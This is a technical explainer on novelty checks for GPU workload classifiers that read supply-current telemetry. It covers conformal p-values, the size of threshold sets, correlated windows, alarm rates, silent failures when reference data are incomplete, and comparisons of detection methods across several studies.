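With a threshold set of n windows, the monitor can convert a novelty score into a conformal p-value. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, give the standard formula:

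p = (1 + number of threshold-set scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

If n is 99 and three threshold windows score at least as high as the new one, p is 4/100, or 0.04. A monitor with a target false-alarm rate of 5% flags every window whose p-value is 0.05 or less.

For an ordinary window and any target rate α, the guarantee is

P(p ≤ α) ≤ α

The proof uses only the windows' ranks. It assumes that the new window and the 99 threshold windows are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of these n + 1 = 100 windows is equally probable. The new window is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so its chance of being among the five highest is 5%.

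The guarantee holds for any novelty score, even a useless one. If the score were a random number, the monitor would still flag 5% of ordinary windows, but it would also flag only 5% of unfamiliar ones. The guarantee therefore limits false alarms but not misses. A p-value of 0.04 means that about 4% of ordinary windows look at least as unusual, not that the window has a 4% chance of being familiar.

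A small threshold set can't produce small p-values. Kimpson's monitor for a GPU's supply current has 340 threshold windows, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/341, or about 0.3%, however extreme the reading. With a target rate of 0.1%, the monitor would never raise an alarm. It would need at least 999 threshold windows to do so. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) therefore recommends choosing the size of the threshold set according to the smallest p-value that the application needs.

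The guarantee is also an average over all the threshold sets that someone might have recorded. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that a user with only one threshold set may have an unlucky one. If the windows are independent and no scores are tied, the false-alarm rate for a particular threshold set follows a beta distribution. With 340 windows and a 5% target, its standard deviation is 1.2 percentage points, so a rate of 3.5% or 6.5% would be unremarkable. The variation is larger relative to the target when the target is low. Even with 1,600 windows, a monitor with a 1% target could quite possibly have a rate above 1.5%.

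Bates and colleagues also derive a correction that makes the p-values valid for a chosen share of threshold sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 windows, one version raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. This limits false alarms more reliably, but the monitor will miss more unfamiliar windows.

### Why 340 windows may be only two examples

These calculations treat each window as a separate piece of evidence, but all 340 windows in Kimpson's threshold set come from just two runs of about 14 minutes each. A language model was decoding during one run, and the GPU was idle during the other.

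Overlapping windows illustrate the problem. Kimpson's threshold windows last five seconds and don't overlap. If he had started a new window every second, the same two runs would have given 1,692 windows, and the smallest possible p-value would have fallen from 1/341 to 1/1,693 without any more recording.

Removing the overlap doesn't make the windows independent, because all the windows in a run share the same job, settings and room temperature. If a new run is slightly unusual, many of its windows will score high together. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much evidence remains:

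effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of windows per run, and ρ is the correlation between two windows from the same run in whether they exceed the level. With n = 340, m = 170 and a weak correlation of 0.1, the threshold set carries about as much information as 19 independent windows.

Research on wearable motion sensors has found the same effect in classifiers. Dehghani, Sarbishei and colleagues (2019), in *A Quantitative Comparison of Overlapping and Non-Overlapping Sliding Windows*, compared tests on new people with tests that split each person's windows between training and test data. *How Validation Methodology Influences Human Activity Recognition Mobile Systems* reports that splitting them this way raised measured performance by about 10%, and by as much as 16% when windows overlapped.

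Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, adapted conformal methods to grouped data, such as pupils from several classrooms. They give each group the same total weight, however many observations it has. Applied to K runs of telemetry, their method amounts to

p = (1 + sum over the runs of the share of each run's windows that score at least as high) / (K + 1)

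If a new window scores higher than every window in two threshold runs, its p-value is 1/3. Two runs therefore can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 33%, no matter how many windows they contain. Guaranteeing a rate of 5% requires at least 19 runs.

It is better to have more than 19 runs. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the method is overcautious when there are few groups. With 19 runs and a 5% target, the alarm level has to be the highest score in the threshold set, so one odd window could make the monitor much less sensitive. With 100 runs, each weighted equally, the level drops to about the 96th percentile of the scores.

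The requirement is stricter for 95% confidence that a particular monitor's false-alarm rate is no higher than 5%. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (Thai and Nguyen, 2026) shows that this takes at least 59 independent units, even if none of them produces a false alarm. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of no false alarms in 59 units would be 0.95^59, or 4.8%. With 58 units it would be 5.1%, just above the 5% allowed.

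What counts as a unit depends on where the monitor will be used. Thai and Nguyen studied photographs of manufactured products and wanted an alarm level that would also work for a new product. They had between 72 and 191 images for setting each level, but the images showed only three or four products. In all 960 configurations they tried, that was too few products to certify any level for a new one. Similarly, a monitor for new runs on one GPU needs many runs, while a monitor for a whole data centre also needs recordings from many GPUs, and Kimpson had only one.

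### How many alarms can people handle?

With five-second windows, each GPU produces 720 windows an hour. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a GPU doing nothing unusual raises 36 flags an hour, and a thousand such GPUs raise 36,000.

Industrial plants have long experience with too many alarms. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* cites EEMUA 191, a guide to industrial alarm systems, which sets a benchmark of no more than one alarm every ten minutes on average in steady operation. It also describes an incident in which Esso investigators counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift. At 36 flags an hour per GPU, about 20 GPUs would produce that many in the same time. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, recommends that every alarm should be useful to the operator and have a defined response.

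To meet the benchmark for a thousand GPUs together, the monitor could flag only one ordinary window in 120,000. P-values that small would require a threshold set with about 167 hours of non-overlapping recordings and independent windows.

A simpler solution is to require repeated flags. Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm after flagging three of the last five windows, and ends it after five unflagged windows in a row. If windows were independent and 5% of ordinary ones were flagged, only about 0.12% of groups of five would meet this rule. But his monitor starts a new five-second window every second, so neighbouring windows share four seconds of data. One odd second appears in five consecutive windows and could set off the alarm by itself. The rule would reduce false alarms more reliably if the windows didn't overlap, but the monitor would take longer to respond.

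A user might also want to limit the share of alarms that are false. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from a batch of m windows from smallest to largest. It finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k windows. In a demonstration with space shuttle data, 18% of the flags were false, against a target of 20%, and the procedure found 99% of the anomalies.

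For telemetry, this procedure has two weaknesses. Bates and colleagues' proof that it works with a shared threshold set requires the ordinary windows to be independent of one another. The procedure also needs very small p-values. With m = 720, α = 10% and a threshold set of 340 windows, it can't flag anything unless at least 22 windows in the hour look unusual. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) proves that even an arbitrarily extreme score isn't enough in such cases.

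### A monitor for one GPU

Kimpson found no earlier study that tested this kind of monitor on measurements taken outside the chip. He recorded 23.4 hours of supply current from an H200, one of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, and trained an isolation forest on 680 windows of decode, prefill and idling. He set the alarm level at 0.629, the 95th percentile of the scores from the two threshold runs, which he recorded on a later day. With 340 windows, this is almost the same as flagging windows with p-values of 5% or less.

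On a separate test day, the monitor flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle windows. Both rates are far below the 5% target, partly by luck. Idling happened to score higher on the day of the threshold recordings, when 9% of idle windows exceeded the level. Of the 17 threshold windows above the level, 16 were idle. If the idle run had been like the one on the test day, the level would probably have been lower and the false-alarm rate on decode higher. When Kimpson resampled the two threshold runs, the level varied between 0.545 and 0.641. Scikit-learn's fixed level of 0.5 is below this range and would have flagged more ordinary work.

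In each of the five decode runs, the monitor flagged only the first window, so startup seems to look different from steady decoding. A site with many short jobs will have this pattern far more often than Kimpson did, so its reference data should contain many startups.

With the repeat rule, the monitor raised one alarm in 8.35 hours of idling and none in 0.475 hours of decode. The decode result is weak evidence of a low alarm rate because, if alarms occur at random, a true rate of 6.3 an hour would still give a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. That rate is slightly above the benchmark for industrial plants. The test day included no prefill, so the false-alarm rate on new prefill runs is unknown.

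The reference data must also cover normal day-to-day changes. In a separate experiment, Kimpson used only ten windows from about four minutes of one decode run as the reference. On average, this check flagged 11% of the other windows from the same run and 29% of decode windows from other days. The 11% is close to what so small a reference should produce, because a rule that flags anything scoring higher than all ten ordinary windows has a false-alarm rate of 1/11, or 9%. The increase to 29% suggests that decoding looks different on other days. The main monitor had a larger reference from several days and a different alarm rule, so its rate of 0.6% isn't directly comparable.

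Changes in conditions can break the guarantee in other fields too. Thai and Nguyen used four clean photographs of each product to set an alarm level with a target false-alarm rate of 20%. When they added noise to the test photographs, the rate rose to 34% on one collection but stayed below 20% on another.

The study has other limits. All the AI work used a single small model with 168 million parameters, whereas large commercial models have hundreds of billions. The probe missed the current that the GPU draws through its slot. The recorder had no filter against very fast fluctuations, and in idle recordings these may have exceeded the intended signal by up to 13 to 1. Since idling largely determined the alarm level, different equipment might produce a different level.

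### Loud and silent failures

If the people who set up a monitor forget to record some kind of ordinary work, the check may fail in a way they notice at once or not at all. Kimpson calls these loud and silent failures. He fitted new forests only to decode, leaving out prefill and idling, and tried two sets of thresholds.

| Work used to fit the forest | Work in the threshold set | Alarm level | Prefill windows flagged | Idling on the test day |
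|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | 0.629 | 0.6% | One alarm in 8.35 hours |
| Decode | Decode | 0.569 | 100% | In alarm 99.97% of the time |
| Decode | Decode, idle | 0.786 | 0% | No alarms |

When idle windows were missing from both sets, the monitor was in alarm during almost all the idling on the test day. A monitor that does this is useless in practice, but anyone who looks at it will realise that the reference data are incomplete. The earlier test in which Kimpson left out only prefill failed in the same obvious way.

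The check failed silently when idle windows were in the threshold set but not in the data used to fit the forest. The forest gave these windows very high scores, as it should for unfamiliar work. But they made up half the threshold set, so the highest 5% of scores all came from idle windows, and the alarm level rose to 0.786. It was 0.569 for the same forest with a decode-only threshold set, and 0.629 for the complete reference data.

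At this level, the monitor raised no alarms on decode or idling, so its false-alarm record looked perfect. It also stopped flagging prefill, which should have clearly failed the check because it was missing from both sets. Leaving idling out of one set had hidden this gap. The monitor could also barely detect other unfamiliar work. It flagged only 0.17% of the windows from known training runs, whereas the monitor with complete reference data flagged all of them.

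The guarantee for conformal p-values doesn't protect against this failure. The threshold set still represented decode and idling fairly, so few of their windows exceeded the alarm level. The monitor kept false alarms within the guaranteed rate but missed nearly everything else.

Faulty recordings in the threshold set can have the same effect. Suppose the set has 999 windows and the target rate is 1%, so the monitor flags a window if at most nine threshold windows score at least as high. If a logging error stored ten of the threshold windows in the wrong unit, they will probably score higher than any correctly recorded window. Every correctly recorded window would then have a p-value of at least 11/1,000, so the monitor would never flag one, however unfamiliar the work.

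Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) proved in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* that stray unusual examples in the threshold set make the check too cautious about raising alarms if these examples tend to score higher than ordinary ones. They found the same in experiments on nine datasets. Automatically deleting the highest-scoring examples also removes ordinary windows that happen to look unusual, which raises the false-alarm rate above the target. Bashari and colleagues instead recommend that a person examine a limited number of the highest-scoring examples, such as 50, and delete only those that don't belong.

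Separate alarm levels for different kinds of work can also limit this problem. *Localized anomaly detection with a calorimeter normalizing flow* (2026) describes a particle physics experiment that sorts measurements into five energy ranges and compares each new measurement only with threshold examples from the same range. The false-alarm guarantee then holds within each range. If Kimpson's decode-only forest had used separate levels, the high idle scores wouldn't have raised the level for decode. But a monitor would need information about which kind of work is expected, for instance from the job scheduler, and each kind would need enough threshold runs of its own. Adding idle windows to the data used to fit the forest is simpler.

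Comparing the threshold scores of each kind of work would also have revealed the mistake before the monitor went into use. For the decode-only forest, idle windows scored far higher than decode windows. When one kind of known work supplies nearly all the highest scores, the people running the monitor should check whether the novelty model was trained on that kind of work.

### Test inputs for the check

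A monitor that raises no alarms may be working well, or it may be unable to detect unfamiliar inputs. More ordinary recordings can't show which, so the test has to include inputs known to be unfamiliar. Kimpson's training runs served this purpose, and a single one of them would have exposed the silent failure.

The easiest test inputs come from the reference data. One can remove each kind of known work in turn from both the fitting data and the threshold set, refit the model, and check that it flags the missing kind. Other useful test inputs are a steady job with a 15-second idle gap, a window with half the power readings replaced by zeros, and a window with power in milliwatts. Recordings of real work at unusual batch sizes are better, because edited windows may lack changes, such as a drop in temperature, that would accompany a real difference. None of these test inputs should go into the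 threshold set, since they would raise the alarm level.

Some test inputs should be only slightly unfamiliar. A power reading a thousand times too large may set off an alarm even when the level is far too high to catch subtler changes, so a monitor that passes only such easy tests could miss an unusual batch size. Scores for known and unfamiliar work can also overlap. In Kimpson's study, with the complete reference data, the highest score for known work was 0.68 and the lowest for unfamiliar work was 0.66.

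The number of independent test inputs matters as much for detection as it does for false alarms. If a monitor flags all of 59 independent test runs, we can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of runs from the same source. A hundred windows from one test run would be much weaker evidence. Refitting the model, changing the monitoring software or updating the GPU driver can each alter the scores of both familiar and unfamiliar work, so the tests are worth repeating after any of these changes.

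## How well do these checks work when tested?

The worse a monitor's classifier performs on unfamiliar inputs, the more the monitor needs a novelty check. On new hardware, GPU classifiers range from almost perfect accuracy to worse than a coin toss, depending largely on which recordings they were trained on.

### Classifiers on new hardware

Rahman and Tajdari left out one GPU model at a time, trained the forest on the other eight and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy on undisguised work was 100% for eight of the nine GPU models and 99.80% for the B200. They also trained forests on one GPU model each. When a forest trained on one data-centre GPU was tested on another, accuracy was consistently above 90%, but forests trained on a consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs.

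A forest treats all readings above its highest threshold the same, which probably explains much of this. A forest trained on the laptop chip, which has 6 gigabytes of memory, can't use memory to distinguish a 20-gigabyte model from a 70-gigabyte one. Power draw may well cause the same problem.

Varied training data can even work better than data from the chip being tested. A forest trained and tested on separate runs from the laptop chip reached 95.14%, while one trained only on data from the other eight chip models labelled all of the laptop chip's windows correctly.

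Some of these tests are easier than they sound. When the H200 is left out, the training data still includes two versions of the H100, which belongs to the same generation as the H200. The remaining GPUs also ran many of the same programs as the H200. The near-perfect results therefore apply to familiar programs on a new chip, and an unfamiliar program on a new chip could be much harder.

### Two forests and one prefill run

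In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) trained forests on the supply current of an H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI computing. On language models missing from the training data, the forest separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy.

Kimpson rebuilt two versions of this forest from the published recordings and ran them on his own recordings. He built one from the ordinary recordings alone and the other from those plus 680 recordings of deliberately disguised training, because such classifiers are less accurate on some disguised work.

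| Kimpson's windows | Labelled training by the ordinary forest | Labelled training by the forest with extra recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 100% | 100% |
| Decode | 0% | 0% |
| Prefill | 2.4% | 100% |
| Decode and prefill together | 0.4% | 16.7% |

The two forests agree on training and decode windows but disagree on almost all prefill windows, which are ordinary inference. Both passed Kimpson's test, which required a forest to label at least 80% of training windows as training and at most 20% of decode and prefill windows combined as training. The forest with extra recordings labeled every prefill window as training, but it still passed because there were five times as many decode windows, which kept the combined share below 20%.

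The prefill windows all came from one 170-window run with one small model. The rebuilt forests were also less accurate than the originals, at about 91% on Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings, and the two sets of recordings were filtered differently. But Kimpson gave both forests the same features from the same windows, so the equipment alone can't explain why they disagreed. As he points out, a user can't tell from either forest's training data which result to expect.

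Recording on the right GPU didn't solve the problem either. Kimpson trained another classifier on 300 recordings from the same GPU and probe as his test windows, and it flagged all the prefill as a training workload. A classifier whose training data included the prefill run flagged 4% of it that way.

### Predictions in Google's server fleet

Similar failures occur in large commercial data centres. In 2024, Gohil, Dev and colleagues studied models that predict how much memory bandwidth a mix of programs will use on a server (*The Importance of Generalizability in Machine Learning for Systems*). Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can exchange data with memory. The models' inputs resemble telemetry features, since they include percentiles of processor, memory and network use, along with the server's specifications.

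The researchers collected 1.2 million examples from four types of server (Quartz, Jade, Topaz and Opal) and trained six kinds of model. The models' average errors were between 6.6% and 8.5% of the true value on held-out examples from the same four types, and between 56% and 94% on a fifth type, Amber. A random forest had the lowest error on both. A neural network was almost as accurate as the random forest on the original four types, with an error of 7%, but its error rose to 94% on Amber.

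The researchers then tried a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. Each run draws new weights from these ranges, so predictions for the same input vary slightly. They ran the network 100 times per input and used the average as the prediction and the standard deviation as its uncertainty. The table shows the results after training on Quartz and Topaz only.

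| Server type | In the training data? | Average error | Uncertainty (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz and Topaz | Yes | 8.0% | 1.0 |
| Jade | No | 12.8% | 1.9 |
| Opal | No | 11.8% | 3.4 |
| Amber | No | 56.0% | 15.0 |

Going by these averages, any limit between 3.4 and 15 would accept the predictions for Jade and Opal and reject those for Amber. Such a limit would be better than rejecting every new server type, since the errors on Jade and Opal were only moderately higher than on familiar servers. But uncertainty didn't closely match error, since Opal had almost twice the uncertainty of Jade and a slightly lower error.

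The evidence comes from only three new server types, and the model failed badly on just one of them, Amber. Amber's processor use looks very different from that of the others in the published histograms, so a range check or a distance test might have caught the problem too. Gohil and colleagues don't report such a test on these servers. They suggest that a simple distance is enough when there are few features and recommend a Bayesian model when there are many.

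### Three kinds of check on two live systems

*When Machine Learning Isn't Sure*, a 2026 paper by Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues, repeats the Google results and adds experiments with two other systems. One of them, Sinan, decides how much processor capacity to give each part of a web application. It was trained on loads of up to 150 users. The researchers raised the load on a seven-machine cluster by 50 users every two minutes. Up to 150 users, almost every response met its time limit. At 200 users, 5% of responses missed the limit, and at 450 users, over 22% did.

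The programs hadn't changed, but with more users, each request returned more posts and took longer, in a way that Sinan's training data didn't cover. Higher load alone had made the inputs unfamiliar, as an extreme batch size can for a GPU classifier.

Gohil and colleagues compared three ways to decide when to ignore Sinan and use a simple rule based on processor use:

- The distance check measures how far an input is from the centre of the training data, after Sinan's network has converted both to its internal features. It rejects inputs beyond the 90th percentile of the training distances.
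- The conformal check looks at the errors that Sinan made on 3,850 separate calibration examples, giving nearby examples more weight. It finds the error q that 90% of the weight doesn't exceed, and rejects the prediction if the interval from q below it to q above it is too wide.
- The Bayesian check replaces Sinan's model with a Bayesian network and rejects predictions with a high standard deviation relative to their mean.

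All three reduced late responses without using much more processor capacity. The Bayesian network did best, reducing them by 4–16%, but it used 760 megabytes of memory and nearly all of a processor's time. The conformal check reduced them by 2–11% with far less computation and without replacing Sinan's model. The distance check helped less.

The conformal check has a weakness that this experiment might not reveal. Each calibration example gets the weight e^(−distance), and only its share of the total weight matters. If two examples are 10 and 11 units from the new input, the nearer one has e, or about 2.7, times the weight of the other. If the input moves away until the distances are 110 and 111, the ratio is still 2.7. The interval therefore doesn't have to widen as the input gets further from the data. It widens only if the nearest examples had large errors.

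Gohil and colleagues rate conformal prediction highly, in part because its intervals come with a guarantee. But the usual guarantee assumes that the new input and the calibration examples are exchangeable. An unfamiliar load breaks that assumption, so the results on Sinan are better evidence for the method than the guarantee is.

The other system, Heimdall, predicts whether a storage drive will be slow to answer a request, and has only a few microseconds to decide. The Bayesian network took 238 microseconds and the distance check took 7. The conformal check needed about 500 microseconds with 1,000 calibration examples. With 100 examples it was faster, but it rejected 99.84% of requests.

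Only the distance check remained. When it rejected a prediction, the system sent the request to two drives and used whichever answered first. Plain distance reduced the average delay by 12%, and Mahalanobis distance reduced it by 18%. For the slowest requests, at the 99.9th percentile, the reductions were 56% and 57%. Both thresholds were set to flag 10% of the training data, but in use Mahalanobis distance flagged 17.25% of requests and plain distance flagged 5.22%. The false-alarm rate on training data was therefore a poor guide to the number of alarms in use.

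These results don't prove that the check found the unreliable predictions, because sending any request to two drives tends to make the answer faster, whether or not the prediction was wrong. Comparing the check with a system that sent a random 5% of requests to both drives would show how much the choice of requests mattered.

The paper summarises its comparison of the three approaches as follows.

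| Approach | Efficacy | Time per input | Memory | Works with an existing model? | Needs calibration data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | High | Milliseconds to seconds | Megabytes | No | No |
| Conformal | High | Milliseconds | Kilobytes to megabytes | Yes | Yes, 10–20% of the data |
| Distance | Low to medium | Microseconds | A few bytes | Yes | No |

The efficacy ratings are broad judgements, and the researchers measured the effect of all three approaches on only one system, Sinan. Their distance check stores only the centre of the training data, so it needs very little memory but misses inputs that lie between two kinds of work. The low rating for distance methods may therefore be a poor guide to nearest-neighbour distance, which a telemetry monitor can compute in time.

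### What the benchmark numbers mean

Benchmarks usually report the AUROC, which here is the probability that an unfamiliar input gets a higher novelty score than a familiar one. The AUROC doesn't depend on an alarm level. Another common measure, the false-positive rate at 95% detection, is the share of familiar inputs that a check flags when its alarm level is set low enough to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones.

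Even a check with an AUROC of 0.9 can have a very high false-alarm rate. The table is based on the assumption that scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves with the same spread.

| AUROC | Familiar inputs flagged when the check catches 95% of unfamiliar ones | Unfamiliar inputs caught when the check flags 1% of familiar ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 71% | 11% |
| 0.90 | 43% | 30% |
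| 0.96 | 20% | 56% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 83% |

A monitor that processes thousands of windows a day must raise very few false alarms, so the last column matters most for telemetry. Real scores rarely follow such tidy curves, and two checks with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a particular alarm level.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods on images under common rules. Some earlier researchers had tuned their methods on the same unfamiliar images they later tested on, which makes results look too good. OpenOOD tunes methods on separate images that share no categories with the test images. The table gives AUROCs for four methods on CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet-1K, which has larger photographs in a thousand categories. ASH simplifies a neural network's internal activations before computing a score.

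| Method | CIFAR-10, similar images | CIFAR-10, very different images | ImageNet-1K, harder images | ImageNet-1K, easier images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

No method was best in every test. Among these four, nearest-neighbour distance was best on CIFAR-10 and ASH was worst, but ASH was best on ImageNet-1K. Mahalanobis distance was little better than guessing on the harder ImageNet images. For ImageNet, the researchers sorted the unfamiliar collections into harder and easier ones by how well the methods did on them, so the gap between the last two columns partly results from that sorting.

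These rankings are a poor guide to telemetry. ASH needs a neural network's internal activations, which a random forest doesn't have. Confidence, Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance can all be used with telemetry, but their order changes between two collections of photographs, so it could easily change again for 166 hardware features. Confidence in particular seems to do worse on tables of numbers. Wu and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.57 for new classes, well below any of the results for confidence here.

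### Testing a batch of windows

All these measures apply to single inputs, but a monitor can also compare a whole batch of new windows with the reference data. A batch of a hundred windows may clearly show a change that is too small to see in a single window.

Suppose that novelty scores follow a bell curve and a driver update raises every score by half a standard deviation. A check of individual windows with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag only 13% of the new windows. But the average score of 100 independent windows has one-tenth the standard deviation of a single score, so the same shift is five standard deviations of the average. A test of the average with the same false-alarm rate would almost never miss it.

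The advantage shrinks if the 100 windows come from one run. If any two of their scores have a correlation of 0.1, the windows carry about as much information as nine independent ones, and the test would detect the change only about 45% of the time.

A feature's distribution may change while its average stays the same. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect such a change by comparing the share of windows below each possible value in the two samples and taking the largest gap. With 200 independent windows in each sample, a gap above about 0.14 occurs by chance 5% of the time. If a monitor tests all 166 features, the limit must rise to about 0.21 to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. Testing many features at once is therefore a much less serious problem for batches than for single windows.

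A batch can look unusual even if every window in it is familiar. If 20% of the reference windows are idle and 45% of the new ones are, perhaps because the new ones come from a weekend, the gap in power draw will be about 0.25, which exceeds both limits. The alarm can still be useful, because a change in the mixture of work also changes how many of the classifier's labels are correct, but it doesn't identify any window whose score is unreliable.

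Gohil and colleagues suggest a simpler use of batches, which is to retrain a model when most of its predictions in some period are uncertain. This would catch a large change like the move to Amber. In the driver update example, only 13% of windows exceed the alarm level, so the rule would never trigger retraining.

### Do the methods answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores can't fix many of these failures. A classifier's confidence measures how sure it is of which known label to assign. The distance between features inside a trained network measures whether an input is unusual in terms of those features. Neither measures whether the input came from a different source than the training data.

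Their simplest example is a network trained to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart. This task required features that separate cats from vehicles, but none that separate cats from dogs. When the researchers tested the network on dogs, Mahalanobis distance on its internal features had an AUROC of 0.537, because those features retained little of the visible difference between dogs and cats.

To estimate how much information such networks lose, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using the networks' internal features. A real monitor couldn't do this, because it has no labelled examples of unfamiliar inputs. Even with these examples, the classifier still had an error of over 5% on the largest network they tested. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible. That seems too strong, since a curved boundary could find differences that a linear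 classifier misses, but the result does show that the two groups are hard to separate.

Even when the features capture how unfamiliar data differ from the training data, irrelevant features can obscure that difference in a distance measure. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average when it used only the combinations of features that best revealed a given unfamiliar dataset. But a selection that helped with one unfamiliar dataset made results worse on others, so choosing which features to keep requires knowing what kind of novelty to expect.

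Confidence fails in both directions. Some ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label fits and confidence is low. Several scores based on confidence could barely tell these familiar images from unfamiliar ones, with AUROCs of about 0.6. In another test, the researchers set the level to accept 95% of familiar images. Across 14 networks, these scores then accepted over 60% of unfamiliar images on average. (Papers also call this quantity the false-positive rate at 95%, so it is worth checking which definition a paper uses.)

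Li and colleagues also reject several popular remedies, including Bayesian methods. These measure uncertainty about a model's weights, which shrinks as the training data grow and would vanish with unlimited data, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. This doesn't contradict the results from Google, where the Bayesian network had limited data, but it is a reason not to assume that such a check will improve as a site collects more recordings of the same work.

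Another remedy is to add an extra class for "anything else". The researchers trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network then recognised bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines. For telemetry, an extra class trained on examples of rendering and cryptocurrency mining might miss a new kind of inference server.

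A check that compares windows directly with reference recordings avoids part of the problem with learned features, because no training on labels has removed information. But people still choose which features to compare. Kimpson adapted his 25 from Gargiulo and Kulp, who had selected theirs to separate training from inference. A new kind of work could therefore differ from familiar work in ways that none of the 25 reflects.

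Li and colleagues have a separate objection to checks that ignore labels. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an input x is unfamiliar rises with

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

A model of the reference data supplies only the denominator. Ranking inputs by that alone means assuming that unfamiliar work is spread evenly over all feature values. The assumption depends on the scale used, because work spread evenly over power in watts isn't spread evenly over the logarithm of power.

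In their example, familiar values come from a bell curve centred at 0 and unfamiliar values from one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An accurate model of the familiar values flags values far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 0.86. A very inaccurate model, centred far to the left of all the data, flags only high values and has an AUROC of 0.92. A model that describes familiar data more accurately can therefore be worse at detecting unfamiliar data.

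The best answer to the objection is that, in the same example, the inaccurate model does better only because the unfamiliar values happen to be high. If they were centred at −2 instead, its AUROC would fall to 0.08, while the accurate model's would stay at 0.86. If someone knows what unfamiliar work will look like, it makes sense to use that knowledge. Otherwise the accurate model is safer because it doesn't depend on guessing the direction of the change, though it may still miss some kinds of new work.

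### Novelty is not the same as error

A monitor's user mostly wants to know whether a label is likely to be wrong, and a novelty check gives only indirect evidence of that. When Rahman and Tajdari left the B200 out of the training data, their forest still labelled 99.80% of the B200's windows correctly. A perfect check for new hardware would have flagged all of those windows, and a user who rejected the flagged labels would have lost 499 correct ones for every error avoided. With a forest trained on one consumer GPU, to which the B200 is equally new, the same check would have rejected mostly wrong labels in many of the tests.

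Li and colleagues tested a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Checks based on the model's confidence accepted over 95% of the examples from SNLI, a different collection of sentence pairs. Their benchmark counts this as a failure, but SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may well have labelled many of those pairs correctly. If so, accepting them did no harm.

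Zhang and colleagues deal with this by redefining "familiar". In what they call full-spectrum detection, a blurred photograph of a dog counts as familiar if dogs were in the training data, because the classifier should still recognise it. A good check then has to flag new classes and ignore changes of style. All the methods they tested performed considerably worse on this than on the standard task. For telemetry, a good check would accept an ordinary training run on a new GPU but flag an unknown program on a GPU already in the training data.

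Classifiers also make errors on familiar inputs. Suppose a monitor receives 900 familiar windows and 100 unfamiliar ones, and the classifier mislabels 2% of the familiar windows and 30% of the unfamiliar ones. That makes 18 errors on familiar windows and 30 on unfamiliar ones. A perfect novelty check would remove the 30 errors on unfamiliar windows, along with 70 correct labels. The other 18 errors would remain, so the error rate would fall from 4.8% to 2% but no further.

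A study of a novelty check should therefore report the error rate among accepted windows and the share of windows accepted, as well as the AUROC. It should report the error rate for accepted unfamiliar windows separately, because a combined error rate for 900 familiar windows and 100 new ones can easily hide the results for the new ones, just as decode hid the failure on prefill in Kimpson's comparison. Measuring these error rates requires correct labels for the unfamiliar windows, which don't exist for work that nobody has recorded. In that case, a monitor may only be able to warn that the work is unfamiliar.

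## What should be done when confidence drops?

A drop in confidence can come from lost readings, overlapping classes or work that nobody recorded. Each cause needs a different response, but an investigator can't identify the cause from the score alone, and should therefore look for it before interpreting the score.

### Five checks in order

1. Confirm that the telemetry is complete and in the right units. A 30-second window of nine signals should contain 270 readings, with timestamps one second apart. Every later check uses these numbers, so a fault here can make ordinary work look new.
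2. Plot the raw readings beside training examples. Many features ignore the order of events, while a plot shows whether a low average comes from steady light work, one long stop or a counter that has stuck.
3. Check the range of each feature, then the combinations. A failed range check identifies the feature responsible, whereas a distance or isolation score gives only a total. An extreme feature often raises that total too, so the range check may already explain a high novelty score.
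4. Compare the job's records with the runs used in training. The nine counters don't include batch size, model size or the name of the program, but the job scheduler or the job's settings often do.
5. Read the classifier's score. By this point the investigator knows whether anyone has measured an error rate for windows like this one.

A fault found at the first step also needs a different person to act, because a failing GPU needs a technician whatever program was running on it. At the computing centre that Bidollahkhani and colleagues studied, a script checks every 30 minutes that each machine can still list all its GPUs, and this check finds most GPU failures. An investigator with an incomplete telemetry window should consult the results of a similar check before looking for a new kind of workload.

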